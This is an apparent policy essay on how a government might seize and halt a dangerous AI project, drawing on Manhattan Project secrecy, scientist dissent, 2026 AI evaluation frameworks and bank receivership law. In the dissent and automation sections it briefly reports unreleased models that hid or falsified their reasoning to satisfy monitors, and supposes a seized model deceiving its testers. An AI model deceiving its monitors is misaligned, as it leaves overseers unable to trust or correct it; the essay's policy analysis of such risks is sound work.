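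Many weak watchdogs can be better than one good one. Suppose each of the six groups has a 20% chance, in a given year, of discovering a serious danger and making it public. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 74%. A single cleared committee would need the same 74% chance on its own to replace them. The real figure for the six groups would be lower because they are not fully independent. Journalists rely on employees, and courts rely on people who already suspect something. Even so, losing all six would greatly reduce the chance that a danger becomes public.

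Courts have tended to accept the government's word about secrets. After an air force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the air force refused to hand over its accident report on national security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. A relative found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

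AI companies are not very open either. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026), law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that companies may not disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves even the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose a quarterly government survey of the companies under the Defense Production Act, with confidential answers. A takeover might therefore help more people in government understand the danger of a model that a company never meant to release, while doing little to change what the public knows.

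### What Congress and Truman knew about the bomb

Nearly all of the 500 or so members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for. Officials hid it in general items of the army's budget. In February 1944 Stimson, Bush and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told three leaders of the House about the project, and a few senators heard about it that June. These leaders helped get the funding passed without debate.

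As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war production, and its staff noticed large, unexplained spending on what turned out to be part of the atomic bomb project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him in June 1943 and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed at once. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but nobody is known to have given him a proper account of the project before Roosevelt died 82 days later. Stimson gave him one on April 25, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

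Secrecy kept Congress in the dark about the American bomb much more effectively than it did Stalin, whose spies had told him more than the vice president knew. When papers found in Strasbourg showed in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to ask whether the United States still needed one.

### Secrets that only prevented embarrassment

Officials in the atomic programme also used secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. There is little evidence that the patients understood what they had been given.

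In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed officials to classify some papers on human experiments as secret for reasons unrelated to foreign enemies. The instruction covered any paper that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

The secrecy lasted long enough to protect most of those responsible. Parts of the story came out earlier, but many of the patients' identities were not public until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of them in *The Albuquerque Tribune*. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 subjects of this and a similar experiment.

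The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, mistakes or embarrassment. That is an improvement, but an official who wants to hide a mistake can often find a national security reason too. Suppose a seized model deceived its testers for a month. The logs would humiliate the managers and might also help a foreign government understand the model. If officials classified the logs, people without clearances could not tell whether they did it to avoid embarrassment or to protect national security.

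### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is well justified for model weights and dangerous methods. A single theft of the weights could undo a halt, because the thief could run the model and perhaps use it to help develop a successor. Methods are even easier to steal, since a researcher might be able to explain the important part in one conversation. If a seized project had found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the usual chips, publishing that method would help everyone who wanted to continue. So a government that sincerely wanted to halt AI development would need to keep some secrets for a very long time.

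Classification offers more protection than a company's confidentiality agreement. The government investigates people before they see the secrets, watches them afterwards and can send them to prison for a leak. Secrecy is also reasonable for some test results. A report that named the software a model had broken into would help criminals until someone fixed the flaws, and developers who saw the test questions could train their models to pass.

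Still, clearances do not stop every spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos with British approval, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A government that collects models also creates a new target. Several federal officials have publicly worried that the government's early access to companies' models would attract foreign spies, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

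The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the few things a thief could use, and much weaker for information about whether training has stopped, how many people have been hurt, or who is in charge.

### Could cleared overseers do the job?

People who accept the need for secrecy usually suggest that outsiders with clearances check the project on everyone else's behalf. The United States tried an unusually strong version of this for 30 years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went through the committee. Unlike other joint committees, it could send legislation to the floor of both houses.

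The committee had the access and power to restrain the atomic programme, but mostly pressed for more weapons. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1951 he called for spending about $6 billion a year on atomic weapons, several times what the country was then spending. Committee members also championed the nuclear-powered aircraft for years before Kennedy cancelled it.

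Many members simply believed that more bombs would deter the Soviet Union. Some, such as Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Henry Jackson of Washington, came from states with laboratories or weapons plants and had local jobs to protect. But secrecy probably strengthened the members' enthusiasm. They could discuss the details only with one another and with officials, scientists and officers in the programme, many of whom wanted it to grow. And voters could not reward a member for opposing a secret weapon they had never heard of.

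The committee was better at finding careless handling of weapons. In 1960 some members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons under weak control. At one base, a lone American sentry with a rifle guarded German aircraft loaded with them. The members' report helped persuade the Kennedy administration to put electronic locks on the weapons. This is a good argument for having overseers with security clearances, since the public could not have inspected those bases. It also suggests that such overseers at a seized AI project might insist on better security for the model weights long before they questioned the next training run.

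Overseers who object may be unable to say so publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he did not reveal the programme. The public learned about it from leaked documents that June. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their colleagues can take away their access to secrets. Cleared experts outside Congress have no such protection from prosecution.

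### Secret tests in 2026

The US government has already begun to test AI models in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The NSA director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

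The order also called for a framework setting the terms of the voluntary 30-day review, under which the government would help choose which trusted partners got a model early. The order explicitly avoids authorising a compulsory licence, although *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in its title.

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The companies taking part can see the details. According to the AI Now Institute, they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans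 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that other companies, independent researchers and allied governments had to guess what the framework said.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on it told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, only some employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it. Officials reportedly asked companies to hand over models as close to release as possible.

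These details suggest the system would be poor at catching an intelligence explosion. The tests measure skill in cyberattacks and defence, but the first sign of an intelligence explosion might be a model that has started to improve its own successor. A company might use that model internally for months without planning to release it, and so never reach the 30-day review. Secrecy makes this gap harder to fix, because outside experts cannot study the tests and point out what they miss.

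The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the government's secret framework for evaluating AI. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", since companies were already putting new models through the review. Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved in the discussions.

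On October 30 the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list of what it withheld:

- a seven-page framework dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated May 24
- 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

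The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Perhaps only part of the document is classified, or someone classified it later, but nobody outside the government can tell.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The administration defends the secrecy by saying that tests related to national security can contain classified information, TechRadar reports. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but it does little to justify hiding the rules that companies have to follow.

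By the end of June, officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), but argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

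The pause was not complete, because the centre and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. A government that ran its own AI project would have an even stronger reason to publish faults in a rival's models but not in its own.

By November the centre had a new name but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position could still find a danger, but the first to hear about it would be the people with the most to lose from the news.

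### What could the government publish?

The US government released some information even about the Manhattan Project. On August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it published a long official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. The account explained the general physics and how the project had worked, but left out most of the engineering needed to make a bomb. Some officials thought it revealed too much, and Soviet scientists studied it. But it let Americans discuss a weapon their government had built without consulting them.

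A government that had seized an AI project could be similarly selective.

| Information | Publish? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The fact and date of a halt | Yes | Rivals learn that something alarmed officials |
| Who can end the halt, and how | Yes | Very little |
| Power use at the known data centres | Yes | It helps attackers slightly, though satellites already show the sites |
| The number of serious incidents | Yes, after urgent repairs | It hints at what the model can do |
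| Overall test scores | Usually | Rivals learn how far behind they are |
| Test questions and unrepaired software flaws | No | Developers could cheat, and criminals could attack |
| Model weights and new training methods | No | Others could continue the work |

The fact and date of a halt are the easiest details to justify disclosing. Nobody can build a model from the sentence "Training stopped on March 3", but a journalist can ask about it, a former employee can contradict it, and Congress can demand an explanation if the electricity bill goes up in April. The Protect Democracy case shows how little such disclosure would give away. The government refused to release the records' contents but listed each record's date and length, and even that gave outsiders something to question.

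Announcing a halt does carry some risk. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Similarly, if officials announced that they had stopped because a model had found a much cheaper way to train its successors, others would start looking for it. Officials could avoid this by giving the date and scope of the halt at once and the technical reason later, or only to cleared experts.

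Outsiders can't rely on a date if the people running the project can announce it falsely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for "verifiable evidence" about AI in place of "institutional faith". Congress could partly meet this request by giving a cleared inspector the right to publish one of three short statements every month: that training has stopped, that it has resumed, or that officials prevented the inspector from checking. None of these would reveal how the model works. If a month passed without a statement, outsiders would know that something was wrong.

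## Could scientists and engineers inside a seized project stop it?

The people who build a frontier model might notice before any inspector that a seized project had become dangerous, and for now no government could train the next model without some of them. They could resign, refuse particular tasks, petition the people in charge, talk to the press, or quietly work more slowly. Scientists and engineers have tried most of these methods since 1944. They have started public arguments and once made a large company give up a contract, but in the best-known cases the government carried on without them.

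### One physicist leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, written some 40 years later, he recalls General Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year Rotblat could see that Germany had given up on the bomb, as the papers from Strasbourg confirmed, and he asked to go home.

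Security officers responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved the conversations they had invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

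Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. His departure had no visible effect on work on the bomb. His colleagues could hardly follow his example because they did not know he had left on moral grounds.

Rotblat learned why others stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He believed these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used.

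### Two appeals that never reached the president

In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it in war. The committee warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and that America would be especially vulnerable because its cities were crowded.

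Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave the report to an assistant, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Compton also sat on the four-man scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee. On June 16, the panel wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and the Interim Committee sided with the panel on June 21, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

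Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research, made the next attempt. He had already taken his objections to James Byrnes, who refused to pass them to Truman. On July 17, the day after the first bomb test, he finished *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

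Szilard and 69 others signed the petition in Chicago. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, before the army stopped the petition there. Officers argued that it was a security risk because it implied the project had a usable bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

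Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to an army officer, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the air force bombed Hiroshima.

Neither Franck nor Szilard asked the government to stop making bombs, and few of their colleagues would have supported such a request. In July, 150 scientists in Chicago answered a poll on what to do with the bomb. Daniels reported the results to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Only 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Most preferred some kind of demonstration first, and three wanted to keep it secret and unused.

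The Chicago scientists also had little work left to withhold. Their laboratory had already done its most important work, on the reactors that made plutonium, and they could all have quit in July without delaying the first bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos could have delayed it, but Teller never collected signatures there.

Several signers seem to have suffered for signing. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. Few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war, either because they could not get a clearance or did not want to.

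### Refusing from outside

Scientists who do not work on a weapon can criticise it more freely, but they may have no work on it to withhold. In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons, which his government wanted for its new army. Some nuclear scientists had already tried to change the government's mind in private. A week after Adenauer's remark, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published a protest. They pointed out in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* that each of these weapons could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They urged the country to give up all nuclear weapons and promised not to help make, test or use them.

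The Göttingen Eighteen attracted attention around the world, and a mass movement against nuclear weapons followed the next year. The physicists did not suffer for their protest, and *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011) finds that they gained prominence. It also finds that they acted partly out of moral responsibility and partly to advance the political interests of their field. The West German parliament still voted in 1958 to equip the army with nuclear weapons, as Time reported.

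The scientists' refusal does not explain why West Germany never built a bomb. The country had already promised in a treaty not to make nuclear weapons, as a British minister reminded Parliament (Hansard 1960). The plan was for German forces to carry American warheads that stayed under American control (Hansard 1958), so the Eighteen had refused work that nobody was asking them to do.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, offered research contracts to universities. In 1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting pledges not to seek or accept these contracts. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57% of the professors in the top 20 physics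 departments, according to the optics magazine OPN.

SDI recruited other researchers despite the boycott. At Cornell, where the boycott began, the head of electrical engineering estimated that up to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, according to *Physics Today*. *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used the money to grow semiconductor crystals and said that, for him, SDI was not about shooting down missiles. An SDI official also pointed out that the programme did very little basic research, the work that most of the physicists could withhold.

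Staff at national and industrial laboratories were better placed to slow SDI, but they usually had no say over who funded their work. For them, signing the pledge might have meant promising to resign, so opponents drafted a letter to Congress for them to sign instead. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, though technical problems, cost and the end of the Cold War explain this better than a shortage of physicists. The boycott probably had more effect by showing Congress that experts doubted the plan than by depriving SDI of researchers.

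### Google leaves the Pentagon and comes back

Google's staff had a clearer success in 2018. Early that year the website Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to leave "the business of war", according to BNN Bloomberg (2018), and about a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google did not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019.

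The contract was small, which made it easier to give up, although managers had hoped it would lead to bigger ones. The Pentagon continued Maven. The Next Web (2019) reported that the data company Palantir was doing the work by December 2019.

The protest also led Google to promise not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. It dropped those promises in February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In spring 2026 more than 600 employees, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to oppose a classified contract with the Pentagon. CXM's *What Google DeepMind’s Union Vote Tells Us About Leadership* reports that Google signed the contract anyway.

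In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes concluding, during a dispute over immigration enforcement, that Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. Turner thought one might even be enough if it was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Turner left.

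Fewer people protested in 2026 than in 2018, and they made larger demands. The Pentagon also needed Google less, which was one of eight companies in its May 1 agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

DeepMind's British staff voted that month to form a union, and some considered a "research strike". Strikers would hold back work likely to improve Gemini, Google's main model, while making enough small updates to avoid detection, according to AutoKaam's *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch*. It would be hard to know whether anyone had tried this. A hidden slowdown might delay a model, but it cannot win public support while it stays secret, and officials running a state project might prosecute it as sabotage.

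In October the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli armed forces. She told the BBC, in an interview summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha, that Google's rules in principle barred her from criticising it for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway and, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), helped force Google to stop gagging former staff. Her resignation did not end the contracts, but it made it easier for the next person who left to explain why.

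### When does dissent work?

The table compares these cases on the conditions that seem to give dissenters influence.

| Case | Were they hard to replace? | How many acted? | Could the public hear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Not by then | 1 | No | The project continued |
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Not by then | 137 | No | The president never saw it |
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | Yes, but nobody needed them for a bomb | 18 | Yes | Parliament voted for nuclear arms |
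| SDI boycott, 1985–86 | Only for some basic research | About 6,500 | Yes | Others took the money |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, for Google | Over 4,000 | Yes | Google left and Palantir took over |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Some were | Over 600 | Yes | Google signed |

Google's managers gave in to employees over Project Maven because they needed thousands of skilled people who could easily find other jobs, and the contract was worth much less to the company than those people were. But the Pentagon could wait for another supplier. Dissenters could only stop a whole programme, rather than one employer's part in it, if they included most of the people able to do the work, wherever they were employed.

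Timing matters as well. Researchers can withhold a model they have not built yet, but not one whose weights the government already holds.

All these people also objected to how a technology would be used. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left because of existing military contracts, not fear of an AI catastrophe. Researchers who thought the next training run might kill them and their families would have a stronger motive to refuse, and might persuade more of their colleagues.

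### What a takeover would change

Classification would make it harder for dissenters to find one another, because a researcher who saw an experiment go badly wrong might not know that other teams had seen the same thing. Speaking to a reporter, as Liguori did, could also lead to prison rather than a dispute with a former employer.

Officials could use security clearances to choose who stayed. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief under Reagan, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he did not much want to fund scientists who spoke out against the department's aims. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Foreign researchers on work visas would be especially vulnerable, since they might have to leave the country if they resigned.

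Officials would also appeal to patriotism. They could tell researchers that China would win if they left. The hope of ending the war with Japan similarly kept some of Rotblat's colleagues at work. Some staff might reasonably trust an elected government more than a company that needed to make a profit. In a war, the government might not have to persuade everyone, because some staff could be soldiers, who cannot resign. Two of the people who signed Szilard's petition were soldiers in the army's technical detachment.

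A takeover might still drive many people out. The project could lose more staff to the clearance rules alone in the first month than Google has lost to any protest. Other researchers might leave because they never agreed to work for the government, particularly if rival companies were still hiring.

### Could the project run without its staff?

A mass resignation would slow the project less if less of the work still needed people. Suppose that half the time it takes to develop a new model is spent on work done by people, and the other half on work done by computers. If half the staff leave, the human part takes twice as long, and the whole job takes 50% longer. The table shows the same calculation for more automated projects, assuming that nobody new joins and that the remaining staff work no faster.

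| Share of the time that depends on people | Delay if half the staff leave | Delay if nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% longer | 5.5 times as long |
| 10% | 10% longer | 90% longer |
| 1% | 1% longer | 9% longer |

If everyone left, the project would stop in all three cases, because even the last 1% needs somebody. But some people would almost certainly stay, and Brookings warns that others will replace those who resign from AI companies.

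The people most worried about the danger would probably leave first, so the project might become both slower and less careful. A researcher whose resignation would delay the next model by only a week might do more good by staying to check whether that model was deceiving its testers. But those who stayed might keep putting off their objections, like the physicists at Los Alamos who wanted to see the bomb tested first.

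Automation is already reducing the influence of scientists and engineers. The newsletter Obsolete argued in May 2026 that AI researchers are irreplaceable for now but are working to make themselves unnecessary, and that their bargaining power will disappear before everyone else's. This suggests that a state could eventually run a seized laboratory with only the weights, the chips, some technicians and a few loyal managers. If the takeover came during an intelligence explosion, the staff might lose their power to stop the work when they most wanted to use it.

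An automated laboratory would still need someone to judge whether its research was safe, and the people best able to do that might be the ones who had left. Officials could ask the models to check themselves, but that would work only if the models were trustworthy.

### Alarm at Anthropic and OpenAI

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models, far more powerful than the public ones, that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A government that replaced its researchers with such models would be relying on the systems the researchers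 had warned about.

Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Development would continue, and almost no one but the staff could warn the public about those models.

It is hard to say how common these sources' views are, because the sources were anonymous and alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss their concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and it said it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. Staff pressure may or may not have caused that delay.

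Scientists and engineers at leading AI projects are currently hard to replace, know colleagues at rival companies and can talk to the press. If enough of them refused to work on a training run, they would have a better chance of stopping it before a takeover than after one.

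## Could a takeover work like the receivership of a failed bank?

When an American bank fails, the government takes control of it to close it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, becomes the bank's receiver. It protects the customers, sells what it can, pays the creditors and then gives up control. Congress could write a similar law for AI companies, requiring officials who seized a dangerous project to wind it down. Much of bank law would be worth copying, but Congress wrote it without having to worry that the government would want to keep a failed bank, as it might want to keep an AI project.

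### How the FDIC closes a bank

The authority that chartered a bank usually decides when to close it. That is either a state banking department or, for national banks, the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less. Tangible equity is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank paid all its debts.

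The FDIC spends those weeks secretly looking for a buyer. It usually hires outside specialists to value the bank's loans, puts the bank's records in a secure online data room and invites healthy banks to submit sealed bids. The FDIC must then choose whichever option costs its insurance fund least. If customers are rushing to withdraw their money, it has to do all this much faster.

According to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, on the closing day the chartering authority revokes the bank's charter, closes the bank and then appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes custody of the buildings, records and loans, and transfers whatever a buyer has agreed to take. If there is no buyer, the FDIC generally pays insured depositors the next business day, up to $250,000 for each type of account.

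The receiver takes over the powers of the bank's managers, directors and shareholders. It can cancel burdensome contracts, usually within 180 days, and has to compensate the other party only for direct losses, not lost profits. It can also hold suppliers to useful contracts, even if a clause lets them leave when the bank fails.

Creditors get at least 90 days to file claims, and the FDIC has 180 days to decide on each one. Creditors then have 60 days to challenge a rejection in court. The FDIC pays its own costs as receiver first, then secured lenders, depositors, other creditors and finally shareholders, who seldom get anything.

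Judges can decide what the receiver owes someone, but by law they can't order it to stop selling or closing the bank. No other government agency can direct the receiver. The receivership ends when the FDIC has sold the remaining assets and made a final payment to creditors.

A large bank may need more time, so the FDIC can move its business into a temporary "bridge bank". The FDIC removes the old directors and any executives who contributed to the failure, and appoints new ones. The bridge bank can last two years, with up to three one-year extensions, before the FDIC must sell or close it.

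The FDIC has a good reason to finish sooner. In a speech reposted by Compliance Alliance, an official compared bridge banks to a "melting ice cube" because they lose value as customers leave. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both lost deposits and value this way after failing in 2023.

### Conservators and closure plans

A conservator has many of a receiver's powers but uses them to save a troubled bank, which it runs until the bank recovers or regulators close it. The FDIC has rarely acted as a conservator and has mostly sold or closed banks instead.

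Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banking groups have also had to write plans for their own closure, known as living wills. Each plan must explain how the group could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without seriously damaging the financial system. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, review the plans. If bankruptcy would still do too much damage, the FDIC can take over the whole group under a separate power called orderly liquidation authority.

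Officials also test whether the banks are ready. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that the FDIC's 2026 exercises for large banks would focus on how fast the banks could fill a data room for buyers. A similar drill could require an AI company to list every copy of its model weights and pause a training run within an hour.

In an article in the *Iowa Law Review*, Zhang (2026) points out that nobody seemed to use living wills or orderly liquidation during the panic of March 2023. Zhang argues that this was partly because Congress designed both for trouble at a single firm, not for a panic across the whole system. Closure plans for AI companies could have the same weakness. If one company's model became dangerous because of a training method that its competitors also used, the government would need to close several projects at once.

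### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best-known American conservatorships, those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, have lasted more than 18 years. The two companies buy home loans from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make more. On September 6, 2008, as the housing market collapsed, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took control of both companies with their boards' consent. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* cites the law behind the decision, which lets a conservator restore a company to health and "preserve and conserve" its property.

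The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and later doubled that limit. In return it received dividends of 10% a year on its investment and the right to buy 79.9% of the companies' ordinary shares. The arrangement achieved its first aim, since the companies stayed in business and eventually returned to profit.

In August 2012, the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with one that took the companies' entire net worth each quarter, apart from a small reserve, and so almost everything they earned. In *Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements*, FHFA defends the change on the grounds that the companies had been borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's own dividends. That was a real problem, but the solution was very profitable for the government. According to Howe (2021), in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage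 giants*, the companies paid about $200 billion over the following years, at least $124 billion more than they would have under the old formula.

Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that FHFA had exceeded its powers. The law barred courts from actions that would "restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator. According to a Federalist Society summary, it also let FHFA act in the interests of the company "or the Agency", meaning FHFA itself.

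The Treasury, the government department with the largest financial interest in the companies, later let them keep more of their earnings. But in January 2025 it regained the right to veto an end to the conservatorships, according to NAHB's *FHFA, Treasury Modify Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Conservatorship Agreements* (2025).

The second Trump administration hoped to return the companies to private investors. In June 2026, however, FHFA's head, Bill Pulte, also became the country's intelligence chief, and analysts expected more delay (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, the effort to privatize them had failed (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to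 privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*).

The conservatorships have lasted partly because of money and partly because officials worry that releasing the companies carelessly could disrupt the mortgage market. The law also set no deadline for ending the conservatorships, so each administration could leave the decision to the next.

Conservatorship would be a bad way to halt an AI project. A conservator with a duty to preserve the company's property would have to preserve the model weights and probably the research team. It could pause training for a while but would have a legal argument for resuming it.

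### Has anyone proposed this for AI companies?

Very few people have proposed a receivership for AI companies, and the most detailed plan would keep the projects going. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by the policy group New Consensus, proposes a new agency, "FDIC-Tech", to take over important AI companies that run out of money. The agency would put a failing company into a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, take all its shares and turn it into a public research institute.

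New Consensus wants these institutes to study safety without pressure to release products, which might slow development. But the plan only covers insolvent companies, so a dangerous company with plenty of money could carry on. The agency could also forbid a failing company from deleting its weights, even if the company had promised to destroy them. That makes sense as a way to protect an asset the public has helped pay for, but it would be a serious mistake if the weights were what made the company dangerous.

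Other proposals borrow different parts of financial regulation. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion piece by the law scholar Frazier in West Hawaii Today, likened AI companies to banks whose collapse would force a public rescue. It recommended more testing, backup systems for public services and more competition. Competition would make any one company easier to do without, but a government that wanted a halt would have more projects to stop.

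ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to proposing a power to seize a project. It would let the government intervene, "subject to prompt judicial review", when existing safety standards were not enough to handle an imminent threat. Such a power could begin a receivership, but the law would still need to specify how officials should close the company.

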